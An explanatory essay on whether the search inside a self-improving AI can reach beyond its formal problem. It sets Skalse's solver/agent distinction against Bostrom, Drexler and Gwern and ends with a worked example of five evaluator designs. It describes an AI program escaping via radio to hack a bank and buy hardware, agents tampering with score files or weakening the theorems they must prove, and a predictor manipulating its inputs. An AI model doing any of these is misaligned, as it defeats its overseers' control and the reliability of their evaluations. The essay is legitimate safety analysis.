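# Does the optimiser inside a self-improving AI have access to the whole system's world model?

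## Solvers, world models and the boundary between a system and its surroundings

An optimiser searches among candidates for one that scores well. Optimisers draw up timetables, fit statistical models and train neural networks. An AI system usually has other parts that store what it has learned about the world, take in data or carry out the result. In an ordinary program, the designer decides how much of that stored knowledge the search can use. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether that decision still holds once the system can improve itself, because a search for improvements might find some that work by changing things outside the computer.

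Suppose a program plans deliveries for a firm with twenty vans. Each evening it receives a list of addresses, a table of driving times and the capacity of each van, and it searches for the routes with the least total driving time. The same system contains a forecasting model, which predicts traffic and late orders and has learned a good deal about the depot, the staff and the office computers from the firm's records. The route search receives none of that knowledge, only the addresses, driving times and capacities. Now suppose the firm lets the program rewrite its own search code and keep any rewrite that finds good routes sooner. This second search looks for better programs, not better routes. Can it draw on what the forecasting model has learned, for instance about the office computers? And would a rewrite count as an improvement if it finished sooner by taking over the accounts department's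 processors?

Part of this already exists in *VRPAgent* (Hottung, Berto and colleagues, 2025), where a language model writes pieces of a route-planning solver. The solver starts with one tour per customer. It then repeatedly removes some customers from their tours, puts them in an order, and reinserts each one where it adds the least cost. The language model writes two functions, one that picks the customers to remove and one that orders them. A genetic algorithm (a search that keeps the best candidates, then combines and alters them) runs each pair of functions on a set of practice problems and scores it by average cost, plus a penalty that grows with the number of lines of code. The researchers wrote the rest of the solver, which stays fixed and guarantees that the routes obey the rules of the problem. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, describes a method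 that goes further by searching for a better heuristic optimiser, whereas earlier methods searched for a single heuristic, or rule of thumb.

### Two senses of "optimiser"

Much of the argument about such programs depends on an ambiguity in the word "optimiser". Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, separated two meanings. In the first sense, an optimiser computes an answer to a formally stated problem, as a linear program solver does when it finds the values that maximise or minimise a linear function within linear constraints. In the second, an optimiser systematically pushes its environment towards certain states, as people do. Skalse called these optimizer_1 and optimizer_2; plainer names are *solver* and *goal-directed system*.

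A system can search through possible solutions without steering the world towards an outcome, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a linear program solver is connected to a simulated world so that the numbers it outputs become actions. Unless somebody designs the connection with some ingenuity, there is no reason to expect those actions to push the world in any particular direction. A tabular reinforcement learner, by contrast, can steer without searching. It keeps a table that estimates the future reward for each pairing of a situation and an action. After each action it adjusts the estimate towards what actually followed, and it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In a small maze, it ends up heading for the exit from wherever it starts, yet no part of it lays out possible routes and compares them.

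Making a solver more powerful does not by itself make it try to influence its surroundings. Skalse compares a computer that solves very large linear programs very quickly with another that solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. The first may well be the better solver.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), which Skalse co-wrote, defines an optimiser by its internal structure, as a system that searches through a space of outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The learning rule that adjusts a neural network's weights is also an optimiser under this definition. One could therefore argue that the tabular learner has a small optimiser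 in its update rule, and that Skalse's example works best as a claim about how the learner picks its actions.

Many systems are both solvers and goal-directed. One example is a robot that predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, searches for the best one and then carries it out. To do this, the robot needs something that makes the predictions.

### World models

A world model is the part of a system that stores what it knows about the world and predicts what will happen. People use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a world model covers the hidden state of the environment, how that state produces what the agent observes, and how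 it changes when the agent acts. Planning depends on knowing how actions change the state. Someone who knows only that umbrellas and rain go together cannot tell whether opening an umbrella will bring rain. A world model can also be partial. For example, the delivery firm's forecasting model may cover traffic well but not cover tax law at all.

A system can contain a world model that some of its parts cannot use. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a player for a car-racing video game in which the world model and the controller are separate. The world model consists of two networks with about 4.8 million parameters in total. One compresses each frame of the game into 32 numbers, and the other predicts the next compressed frame. Neither receives any information about the game's score. The controller, which has 867 parameters, turns what it reads from them into steering, acceleration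 and braking.

The controller averaged 632 points over 100 random tracks when it could read only the compressed frame, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. When it could also read the internal state of the predicting network, it averaged 906, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game. A somewhat larger controller without this access averaged only 788. The comparison covers one game and an old system, but it separates how capable a part is from how much of the rest of the system it can read.

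### The boundary

The route planner and the car racer are both designed on the assumption that a system is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Engineers seldom need to state this assumption. The separation is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the boundary between an agent and its surroundings with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his mind. Because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as indivisible. Most formal theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei, including AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is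 part of the world she is trying to change, and events in that world can alter her own workings. The paper lists four features of embedded agents: they have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

Like Emmy, every real computer is part of its environment. The delivery program runs on a machine in an office, where it draws current and warms the room, and spilled coffee can stop it. This does no harm when the solver is fixed. Its candidates are routes, which are lists of addresses that have no effect on anything while the solver considers them, and it scores each route by adding up entries in a table. The machine does affect the office, but the search never compares candidates by those effects, so it doesn't favour one effect over another. The Cartesian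 boundary therefore works well as a description of what the search selects for, even though it is physically false.

Self-modification disturbs this arrangement. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent can improve itself because, unlike an atom, it has parts to rework. Once the search code can change, the candidates are programs, which have effects when they run. The scoring may also change from a calculation to a measurement of a physical event. The firm can calculate the length of a route from its table, but the obvious way to learn how quickly a program finishes is to run it and time it, and the result depends on the processor, the memory and whatever else the machine is doing. In 2019, Skalse and a commenter on his post disputed whether this gives the search a way out of its formal problem, with Skalse holding that it depends on how the system is designed.

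### Five parts, and access between them

For most purposes, we can describe a design by naming five parts. The *world model* stores knowledge and makes predictions. The *proposer* generates candidate solutions or changes. The *evaluator* scores them by calculation or by measuring what happens when they run. The *editable code* is whatever the proposer's changes can alter, and the *hardware* runs everything else.

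| Part | Delivery program | Route solver of Hottung and colleagues | Car racer of Ha and Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Forecasting model | None of its own, apart from what the language model has learned | The two networks that compress and predict frames |
| Proposer | Process that writes new search code | Language model, under a genetic algorithm | Evolution strategy that tries out sets of weights |
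| Evaluator | Timed runs on delivery lists | Average cost on practice problems, plus the length penalty | Points in the game |
| Editable code | The route search | Two functions | The controller's 867 weights |
| Hardware | Office computer | One processor core when solving | One machine with several cores |

A part's read access is the information it can use, and its write access is the set of parts it can change. In Hottung and colleagues' system, the language model reads a description of the problem, earlier versions of the two functions and some technical files about the solver. It writes new versions of the functions but has no part in the scoring.

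Write access can also be indirect. A proposer may have no permission to edit the evaluator, and yet produce code that, when it runs, overwrites the file where the evaluator keeps its scores. For this reason Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, want grading scripts and logs in read-only storage, outside the isolated area where the agent works. Their subject is the harness, the software around a language model that supplies its context, runs its tools and checks its work. They state the improvement of a harness as a problem of constrained maximisation:

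maximise E[R(τ)] over harnesses h, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ B and G(h, h₀) = 1

Here τ is the record of one run on a task, and R(τ) is 1 if an external verifier accepts the result and 0 if it does not. C(τ) is the number of tokens the run uses, where tokens are the units of text that a model processes, and B is the budget. G is a gate that admits a new harness only if its changed code actually runs and it does no worse than the original harness, h₀, on tasks held back for checking. Only h varies, while the model's weights and the verifier R are constants, so the formula assumes that no choice of h can alter R. On a real machine, read-only storage is supposed to ensure this.

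*L3M* (2026), which describes a system whose agents extend their own software, shows what can go wrong when an optimiser controls the criteria it is judged by. In a setting with formal proofs, an agent that can edit the theorem it has to prove can weaken the statement or add an assumption, and so pass without any improvement. The paper's remedy is to have someone other than the optimiser hold the specification and the criteria.

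### Three things called self-improvement

Self-improvement means that a system changes the code, weights or procedures that produce its later behaviour. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the term more broadly to include a model revising a draft answer. Revising an answer doesn't change the system, so the narrower sense is the one relevant to the Cartesian boundary. The narrower sense still covers three rather different activities.

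One case is training by a fixed algorithm. Gradient descent calculates which direction to change each weight in a network to reduce the error on the training data, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. The rule and the measure of error stay fixed, even when the system generates its own practice data. Training can still add an optimiser that nobody wrote. Hubinger and colleagues discuss networks that develop their own internal search procedure during training.

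A system can also edit its own software. Shah and Kathrotia describe an inner loop, in which the agent works through a task turn by turn, and an outer loop, which diagnoses failures across many runs, proposes patches to the harness, tests them and deploys those that pass. More generally, an outer loop is any slower process that selects or changes the learner doing the task, such as evolution or an automated search over a learning algorithm's settings. Most self-editing systems patch only the harness that does the task, but some also patch the program that writes the patches.

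A machine might also design its successor, an idea that *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) traces to an informal discussion by I. J. Good in 1966. A successor may have new weights, code and hardware together, so any of the five parts may change. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the initial agent decides exactly what to build, but builds something much more intelligent than itself.

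Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the evaluation criteria or the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers in their survey are of the bounded kind.

### What the optimiser can know, and what its score rewards

The question of whether the optimiser in a self-improving system has access to the whole system's world model has two parts. The first is what information the search can use, whether the designers connected it to the world model or it can build its own. The second is whether a candidate that works by changing the surroundings would score higher than one that does not.

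In the delivery program, the information available to the proposer can vary independently of what the evaluator rewards. Suppose the proposer can read everything in the forecasting model, but the evaluator scores each rewrite with a fixed formula that counts computing steps. The proposer then has full information about the accounts department's processors, but seizing them would not improve its score. Now suppose the proposer makes blind, random edits and the evaluator times each one with a clock. An edit that happened to seize the processors, however unlikely, would score well even though nothing in the search represents processors.

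The car racer contains a harmless example of the same thing. The evolution strategy that tuned the controller's 867 weights never read either of the two networks. It tried sets of weights and received each set's score. It still found weights that make good use of the predicting network, because controllers that used the predictions scored higher. A search can therefore benefit from knowledge it cannot read, as long as the candidates it tests can read it.

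## The dispute over whether a self-improving solver reaches outside its problem

### Bostrom's argument and Skalse's objection

The worry that a search might reach outside its formal problem is older than Skalse's post. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in *Superintelligence* (2014) while discussing tool AI, which is software that works out answers and leaves people to act on them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had introduced the idea of tool AI in 2011, with Google Maps as his standard example. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

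Bostrom imagines a programmer who writes down a formal criterion of success and leaves the software to search for a solution. If its search methods are sophisticated enough, the software may also manage the search, planning which regions to explore, which methods to use, what data to gather and how best to use the available computing power. The plan must meet its own criterion, such as a high enough probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. The software may find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who might interrupt. Bostrom adds that the software can find such plans only when its cognitive abilities are high enough, and that carrying one out may lead to an existential catastrophe.

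In *Two senses of "optimizer"*, Skalse objects that this argument shifts from a strong solver, which gets better at organising its own computation, to a goal-directed system that pursues resources and its own survival. Bostrom doesn't explain how the first becomes the second. Skalse found no good argument that a solver becomes goal-directed merely by becoming powerful, and couldn't think of one himself.

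Bostrom's criterion, the probability of finishing in time, would favour a plan that adds processors, provided the plan worked. But he gives no reason why that plan should be among the candidates. If the question is how best to use the available computing power, the possible answers are schedules, such as searching one region first with four of the eight processor cores, and they don't include buying a ninth core. To consider and carry out that purchase, the planner would need a way to represent purchases, people and off switches in its plans, a way to predict how these would affect the search, and a channel for carrying out the plan. A system with all three is equipped to act in the world.

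*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, also quotes a later passage in which Bostrom says that the safety of a tool AI may be illusory, because powerful internal search can produce unplanned agent-like behaviour. In that case, he says, it would be better to build an agent from the start, so that the programmers can see more easily what determines its output. But if the search needs the three things just listed, a designer could instead withhold them.

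In the comments, Skalse says that he has argued neither for nor against the possibility that a supposed solver turns out to be goal-directed. He thinks Bostrom's argument is inadequate as it stands, and leaves open whether someone could fix it.

### The search for the fastest program

One commenter tried to show how a solver could reach outside its problem. Suppose an optimiser looks for the program that will answer some question soonest. It predicts how long each possible program would take and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. One possible program sends electricity through the computer so that the circuits emit radio waves, which carry a message to a nearby wireless router. Through the router, the program reaches the internet, breaks into a bank account, buys better hardware and has it delivered and plugged in. It then does the calculation on the new machine and finishes before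 the straightforward program would have, so an optimiser that chooses by finishing time would choose it.

According to the commenter, the system steers its surroundings to solve the original problem sooner, but does not try to put the solution into effect. A delivery program of this kind might take over the office computers without trying to ensure that any van arrived. The commenter accepted Skalse's distinction and agreed that genuine solvers exist, some of them fairly powerful, but held that the Cartesian boundary "is an issue once we talk about self-improving AI".

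This argument is better than Bostrom's in one respect. The candidates are programs, so the optimiser can act by running the winner and needs no separate channel for acting. But it picks the radio program because it predicts that this program will finish first, and that prediction has to account for radio, routers, bank security and delivery times. A predictor that only added up instructions would count a long, useless preamble and rank the program near the bottom. The detour also can save time only on a problem whose calculation would otherwise take longer than the delivery of the hardware.

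The reply was that a superintelligent AI may contain an optimisation algorithm that is not itself superintelligent. Depending on the design, that algorithm may or may not have access to the overall system's world model. Whether self-improvement makes the boundary of the problem an issue presumably also depends on many specific facts about how the system works.

The reply was that the inner program doesn't need access to the system's world model, because it could use its hardware as "quasi-sense organs" and work out a world model of its own. A running program can usually read a clock, and some programs can read the processor's temperature or detect that the same loop takes longer at certain hours. A long enough record of this would show when the office is busy, but is much less likely to show how a bank checks passwords. A program with an open internet connection could look that up, but then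 the designer has already given it the outside world as an input. Studying the hardware also takes time, which puts a candidate program at a disadvantage when the optimiser is trying to save time. Still, withholding the system's world model from the search doesn't guarantee that the search stays ignorant of the outside world. How much it could learn by other means depends on the machine.

The commenter then conceded that the design matters and suggested one that avoids the problem. The optimiser could score each program with a fixed function that estimates speed, instead of measuring actual speed, as computer scientists do when they work out how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. Better hardware wouldn't improve the score, as with the step-counting formula in the delivery example, so this particular problem wouldn't arise.

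The fix has drawbacks that the exchange doesn't cover. A count of steps leaves out much of what makes real programs slow, such as waiting for data to arrive from memory, so the search will sometimes select a program that takes fewer steps but runs more slowly. Often the only way to find out how many steps a program takes is to run it, and running it may affect its surroundings even though the count doesn't reward those effects. If the counter sits in memory that the program can write to, the program could also change its own count, which would replace the old leak with a new one.

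By the end of the exchange, the two sides are closer than they first appear. The commenter now reads Bostrom as arguing that building only the part of an AI that finds things out, and not telling it to act on what it finds, doesn't guarantee that the result isn't goal-directed. Skalse had not claimed that it did. They still disagree on what to presume about a system that nobody has yet examined.

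### Whether every solver is already goal-directed

Another commenter rejected the distinction altogether, with an argument from physics. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to assign "true" or "false" to variables so that a logical formula comes out true. The commenter argued that nobody ever runs the solver's algorithm, A, because it is a mathematical object. People instead run C(A), an arrangement of matter in a computer C, whose states correspond to the steps of A. C(A) has no information about this correspondence. It rearranges the matter it is in contact with, and so it optimises its environment. On this view, a solver is a goal-directed system that engineers have put behind guardrails, and it could get past them through unintended side effects or a gradual widening of its task.

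Skalse granted that a solver can be viewed this way, but thought the view misleading in many cases. He thought that whether the distinction leaks should be examined case by case. His opponent answered that it always leaks, and that the only question is how much.

A third participant found the weak point in the physical argument. Every computer changes its surroundings by running, but a goal-directed system systematically brings about a particular state of them. A program that improves a salesman's tour through small changes warms the room, as the delivery program does, but warming the room doesn't improve any tour's score. If the feedback comes from inside the computer, it favours only states inside the computer. The opponent replied that all feedback comes from the real world, since computers can only be built there. That is true, and it means that a stored score is a physical thing that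 something could tamper with. But this search considers only lists of cities, which can't tamper with the score.

If physics makes every solver goal-directed, as the universal claim holds, then "goal-directed" no longer distinguishes a route planner from a robot that resists being switched off, and we need another word for the difference. The claim is still useful as a warning about proofs. A proof that algorithm A is harmless shows that C(A) is harmless only to the extent that C(A) does nothing of interest besides carrying out A. One commenter proposed describing such a machine as a box whose quarks implement a good solver and do nothing else interesting, and noted that even this doesn't imply the box is safe.

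One defender of the distinction gave brute-force search on an arbitrarily large computer as an example of a very strong solver that steers nothing, but later added that for some problems, evaluating a candidate might mean executing a goal-directed system. This exception covers much of self-improvement, where the candidates are programs and the evaluator often has to run them. Although the search may simply enumerate every program up to a certain length, some of the programs it runs may act on the world, so testing a program can be dangerous even if the search later rejects it.

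### Training from outside

Another commenter agreed with Skalse that a solver won't generally rewrite itself into a goal-directed system. But an outside process such as gradient descent can rewrite it, and the commenter thought it very likely that in many cases a network would be a solver early in training and a goal-directed system later. This comes closer than Bostrom's passage to what Skalse had asked for, since it identifies a mechanism. It also makes the outcome depend on how the network is trained. If engineers train a network to solve linear programs and check each answer against the correct one, the network gets no credit for influencing anything, so gradient descent has no such influence to reinforce. If they train it on tasks in which its outputs change what happens next, steering those events may well raise its score.

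The same commenter pointed out that a solver can cause trouble without becoming goal-directed. Every search procedure has an objective, and if training leaves a network with an internal search that has the wrong one, the search may keep pursuing it competently in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues had examined this problem in their paper on learned optimisation.

According to another comment, any part of an algorithm that nobody can inspect and that "is optimizing for performance" might end up behaving like a goal-directed system, because it can pick up whatever strategies prove effective. It may do so without a good model of its environment, by stumbling on a policy, or way of acting, that works. If so, a designer who keeps the world model away from the optimiser removes one way of finding such strategies, but the optimiser could still find them by chance. This is presumably slower.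 A blind search can find a trick of one or two steps, but a plan that runs through a router, a bank and a delivery firm has many steps, most of which bring no reward until the last one succeeds.

One participant suggested that people may find the jump from solver to goal-directed system natural because evolution, a process that was just running as usual, produced animals that went to the moon. Skalse replied that evolution selects organisms for their ability to influence their environment, not for solving formal problems, so it isn't clear how the example applies to a program that somebody has selected for solving such problems. The reply seems right to me, though it helps Skalse less once success is measured by time on a real clock.

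### Knowledge of the environment

Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for an AI alignment newsletter, suggested that the two kinds of optimiser differ in whether they have knowledge about the environment. Standard examples of solvers have none. But if somebody could encode the workings of the world as a logical formula and ask an extremely powerful SAT solver which actions would achieve some goal, the result would look like a goal-directed system. When another participant asked about a solver that finds plans without executing them, Shah thought it felt more like a plain solver after all, and that one which acted on its plans would be both kinds at once. The writer of another comment proposed instead that the difference is whether the optimiser cares about the environment, but wasn't satisfied with either distinction.

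The case of the unexecuted plans shows that knowing about the world isn't enough to steer it. A solver may have a complete description of the world, but if it only prints its answer on paper, nothing happens until someone reads it. Steering doesn't require much knowledge either, as Skalse's tabular learner shows. Knowledge does affect what the printed answer can contain, however. If a plan for curing a disease draws on a model of hospitals, money and public opinion, it can change all of these when people carry it out.

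Viliam, another commenter, made roughly this argument. An AI that finds a cure for cancer is more useful if it understands that the cure shouldn't be ruinously expensive, cause outrage or lower the patient's IQ by 50 points. The more it understands of such things, the more likely it is to represent its own existence and how people react to it, including the fact that it can't deliver a cure if someone switches it off too early. To prevent this, its makers would have to blind it selectively to such facts. Viliam concluded that not every solver is goal-directed, but the most useful ones are. Skalse found it quite plausible that a system which outputs plans for achieving something in the world would be, or would behave like, a goal-directed system. He was less sure that its makers would have to add the blindness deliberately. If anything, he thought it might be easier to build an AI that leaves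 itself out of its picture of the world than one that doesn't.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety, took Viliam's side. He argued that a system that looks for patterns in everything it has access to will also find patterns in its own reasoning, and may then recognise these as the ingredients of the AI systems it has read about. As a remedy, he imagined software that labels each piece of information as either introspective or about the world, with a mechanical check to ensure that the two never mix. He didn't know how to build it, and worried that cutting off introspection might also spoil the system's reasoning. The proposal amounts to a rule about what can be read inside a single learned model, which has no ready-made parts to separate.

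### Predictions chosen for their effects

Byrnes also gave an example of a solver that becomes goal-directed. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), he recalls that he had once hoped to get a safe AI with general abilities by training it purely to predict. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), he described how this might fail for a system that learns by filling in missing parts of data files. He assumed that the learning algorithm was known and fixed, which excludes searches for better learning algorithms, a case he considers worse.

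The problem arises in what Byrnes calls an interactive environment, where the system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. Suppose a user asks the system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is ...", and then feeds it journal articles about whatever material it names. The system fills in a missing word by looking for the most coherent longer story, much as the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. If it is choosing between pyrite and hematite, and articles on pyrite tend to be implausible nonsense while those on hematite are clear, then the story is less coherent when the answer is pyrite and a baffling article follows. So the system may answer "hematite" partly because of the articles it would then receive.

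A commenter called interstice objected that this is bad reasoning. Given the answer "pyrite", an article about pyrite is bound to follow, so the article's oddity shouldn't count against the answer. A language model that draws each word from its estimated probabilities will name pyrite about as often as it rates pyrite likely on its own. Byrnes agreed that the inference was illogical, but expected practical systems to rely on rules of thumb that sometimes produce it. In his general version of the error, a system believes that X is likely and Y unlikely, then learns that X reliably causes Y. It should raise its estimate of Y. If it lowers its estimate of X instead, its prediction about X has come to depend on X's effects.

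The other objection, from interstice, was that gradient descent gives a model no incentive to manipulate its input. Byrnes had imagined a model that completes a sentence about a new EU law with a plea for help, saying it is trapped in a processor and needs an input of zeros, because a long run of zeros would be easy to predict. But interstice argued that when a model predicts a law on potatoes and the text has a law on corn, training makes "corn" more likely at that point. The plea would almost certainly be a wrong prediction, so training would make it less likely, even if the next words became easier to predict. Byrnes answered that he wasn't assuming a reward for manipulation. He said the plea might arise as a side effect of a combination of habits that training does reward, such as looking for patterns everywhere and considering what a whole passage is about.

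For a model that learns from a fixed set of documents, interstice has the stronger argument. Byrnes himself says that the language models of the time were not in an interactive environment, since their inputs were downloaded documents in a predetermined order. For his mechanism to work, a system's outputs must come back as inputs, and the system must represent this fact and then make a particular mistake in reasoning. He said he didn't know whether existing language models made this mistake, and asked readers to test it.

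The case adds a system in which the part that chooses the output also contains the world model, so there is no connection between optimiser and world model for a designer to leave out. Several of Byrnes's remedies are meant to keep the system from learning that its outputs affect its inputs. For example, developers could fix the training data in advance, or restore the network to its earlier state between an output and the input that depends on it. He considered it a manageable security problem to stop the system from discovering an accidental channel by chance. But he saw no good way to stop it from inferring that such channels exist if its world model includes what AI systems are and how people use them. Another suggestion was to do all the learning in a sealed bunker, on encrypted data, and take the finished model out afterwards. The designer then accepts that the system may learn everything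 and relies on its having no way to act.

### Improvement divided among narrow services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, denies that AI improvement requires the kind of single, self-improving system discussed so far. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. If separate programs automate each task, AI can improve AI at a rising pace without any system having to alter itself. Drexler expects developers to prefer this arrangement because they can gather data from many copies of a product, produce an upgrade centrally, and test it before release.

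The delivery firm could have one service write route-finding code, a second run it on stored lists of addresses, and a third install the best version. None of these services needs the forecasting model, and Drexler holds that a component will lack any knowledge that is absent from its inputs in training and in use. Inference can extend a component's knowledge only to a limited degree. For example, nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. This answers much of the claim that a program could build a world model from its hardware, provided that "inputs" includes the clock and the thermometer. Drexler accepts that some components should know more. A translation service may benefit from extensive knowledge of the world, even though its task is still only to translate.

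The part of Drexler's work most relevant to the fastest-program story is his argument that stronger optimisation can make a system less dangerous, rather than more dangerous as many writers assume. He argues that this can happen when the task has limits in space, time and scope, and when the score penalises resource use and unintended effects. A strongly optimised racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because every seat would slow it down. Likewise, planning a bank robbery takes computation, and a component whose designers have trimmed everything unnecessary won't have the means to do it. Designing a system for a bounded task, with given machine resources and in a reasonably short time, is itself a bounded task, and so is designing the system that does that design work.

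To say "given machine resources" is to assume what the commenter under Skalse's post disputed. Seizing the accounts department's machines worsens a program's score if the evaluator counts every processor the program uses, but improves it if the evaluator counts only the processors assigned to the program. Dividing the work into narrow tasks doesn't determine which kind of evaluator the firm has. Drexler's argument holds for systems that meet his conditions, and he doesn't claim that every collection of services would meet them. He allows that unsafe behaviour could arise unintentionally in tightly coupled arrangements of components, and calls for further study of how to avoid it.

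### The pressure towards agents

A safe design helps only if people use it, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that they will give it up for two reasons.

One reason is economic. Gwern appeals to Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step in a process limits how much speed can be gained by improving the others. If a human check takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, improving the program can at most double the system's speed. The better the program gets, the more the firm gains by removing the person. In chess tournaments where people played with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, wins increasingly came from exploiting human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

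The other reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. Gwern describes "actions" at several levels, each of which tends to improve the result. A network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. A training process can choose which examples to learn from next, an outer loop can choose the network's architecture, and a system in the world can run experiments. Gwern concludes that an algorithm and its environment are separated by many layers rather than a hard Cartesian boundary, and that an algorithm can do more the more layers it can model and control. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

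Gwern's argument is good on what people will want to build but weaker on what a given solver will do. Most of the levels on the list stay inside the computer. Choosing its own training examples does not bring a network any closer to the router, and calling this "agency" risks the slide that Skalse complained of. AlphaGo, the Go program that Gwern cites, reached professional level by predicting human moves and superhuman level by playing against itself. It gained a great deal from acting, but only on a simulated board with fixed rules. A designer might therefore take the gains from agency without giving the system reach into the world. Gwern could fairly reply that the outer layers offer gains as well, and that a competitor will take them.

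The essay's discussion of Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, is more troubling for the defenders of tools. Drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic. Gwern supposes that Google constantly runs experiments on its users and keeps the changes that increase use. On this view, the service has a reward and a wide range of actions, and Gwern suggests that it may be an agent whose goal is hard to see. The route solver inside it can be as harmless as the one in the delivery firm. The steering of users comes from a larger loop in which the company measures what people do and adjusts the product, so inspecting the solver's code would not reveal it.

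*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that stays within that person's resources. The AI is itself one of those resources, and may be the most effective one, so the best plans will use it. The tool then affects the world through the person who accepts the plan. This argument applies to tools whose plans can draw on anything their user owns, but not to a solver that outputs the order in which a van visits twenty addresses. Economists treat the choice between tools and agents as still open, and RAND has modelled a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, against an "Agent World", in which AI does their tasks at least as well as they do and can replicate itself.

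### Which premises are about physics and which about design

Much of the dispute comes from running together premises of different kinds.

| Premise | Kind | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Running a program changes matter outside the formal problem | Physics | Every computer |
| Hardware carries some information about its surroundings | Physics | Every computer, in very different amounts |
| The search can use the system's world model | Design | Where someone connects them, or where they are the same network |
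| Candidates can act while the evaluator tests them | Design | Where candidates are programs and the evaluator runs them |
| Changing the surroundings can raise the score | Design | Where the evaluator measures time or other physical results |
| Someone carries out the plans | Design and use | Where a program or a trusting user executes the output |
| Users prefer systems that act | Economics | Varies with the market and the law |

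The physical premises are also true of the plain route search, which nobody fears, so they can't establish Bostrom's conclusion without the other premises. Those who say "it depends on the design" are right about that. But a running design is also a physical system. Memory chips and the operating system enforce the rule that a program may not write to the counter, so the rule is only as reliable as they are. An engineer who relies on it needs to know how it might fail, and she can't learn that from the algorithm alone.

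The radio program shows that some possible programs would finish sooner by acting on the world, and the fixed estimate of speed shows that a search can be set up not to reward them. Neither thought experiment shows how often these things happen. Vastly more possible programs crash, and a great many merely sort their data a little better. A real search tries a limited number of candidates, so it matters whether it finds an ordinary improvement long before it finds one that involves the router. It also matters how much a program can learn from the timing of its own processor, and whether a company would keep a fixed estimate of speed after a rival that measured actual running time had shipped a faster product. Only trials with real searches on real machines can answer the first two questions. An early example is the evolved circuits that came to depend on physical effects outside their designers'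 plans.

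## A worked example of one solver under five designs

This example is hypothetical, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A solver has one long problem to answer on a computer that performs 10⁹ steps a second. Before it starts, it chooses which program will do the work. Three programs would each give the right answer:

- Program 1 uses the obvious method and needs 10¹² steps, which take 1,000 seconds.
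- Program 2 uses a better algorithm and needs 4 × 10¹¹ steps, which take 400 seconds.
- Program 3 needs 1.1 × 10¹² steps, the most of the three, but it gains outside hardware that makes it 11 times faster, so it finishes in 100 seconds.

Program 3 is a simplified version of the radio program that a commenter on Skalse's post imagined. How it gains the hardware doesn't affect the arithmetic, because the factor of 11 is an average over the whole run, including any time the program spends getting the hardware. Even at 2.75 times the original speed, program 3 would take 400 seconds and tie with program 2.

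### Calculated and measured scores

The evaluator can *calculate* a score for these programs from their descriptions, using a formula, a simulation or a prediction, or it can *measure* a score by running them on the real machine and reading an instrument such as a clock. A calculated score can reflect outside hardware only if the calculation includes something about the outside. A clock reading can reflect that hardware without such a model, because it is lower whenever the program finishes sooner, whatever the reason.

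Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, tried both kinds of score on one search. Their system, AlphaTensor, looks for ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. They first scored each method by the number of multiplications it needs, which can be calculated. They then added a second term, the negative of the method's running time on a particular chip, and changed nothing else. With this measured term, AlphaTensor found methods that ran faster on large matrices than a well-known method of the same theoretical complexity. The new methods used more additions, but they were faster because the compiler, which translates a method into instructions for the chip, could combine their operations more efficiently. Running time was the only information about the hardware that the search received, yet the methods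 it found for one chip did less well on another.

AlphaTensor could not have found anything like program 3, though. Each of its candidates is a set of small whole numbers that specifies which entries to add and multiply, and no such set can obtain more hardware. The solver in this example chooses among programs that can do anything the computer can do.

The table gives the score of each program under five designs.

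| Design | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed count of steps | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹² | Program 2 |
| Time predicted by a model of the isolated machine | 1,000 s | 400 s | 1,100 s | Program 2 |
| Time predicted with the whole world model | 1,000 s | 400 s | 100 s | Program 3 |
| Each candidate run and timed | 1,000 s | 400 s | 100 s | Program 3, if the search ever proposes it |
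| Evaluator that the search can edit | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s | Any of them |

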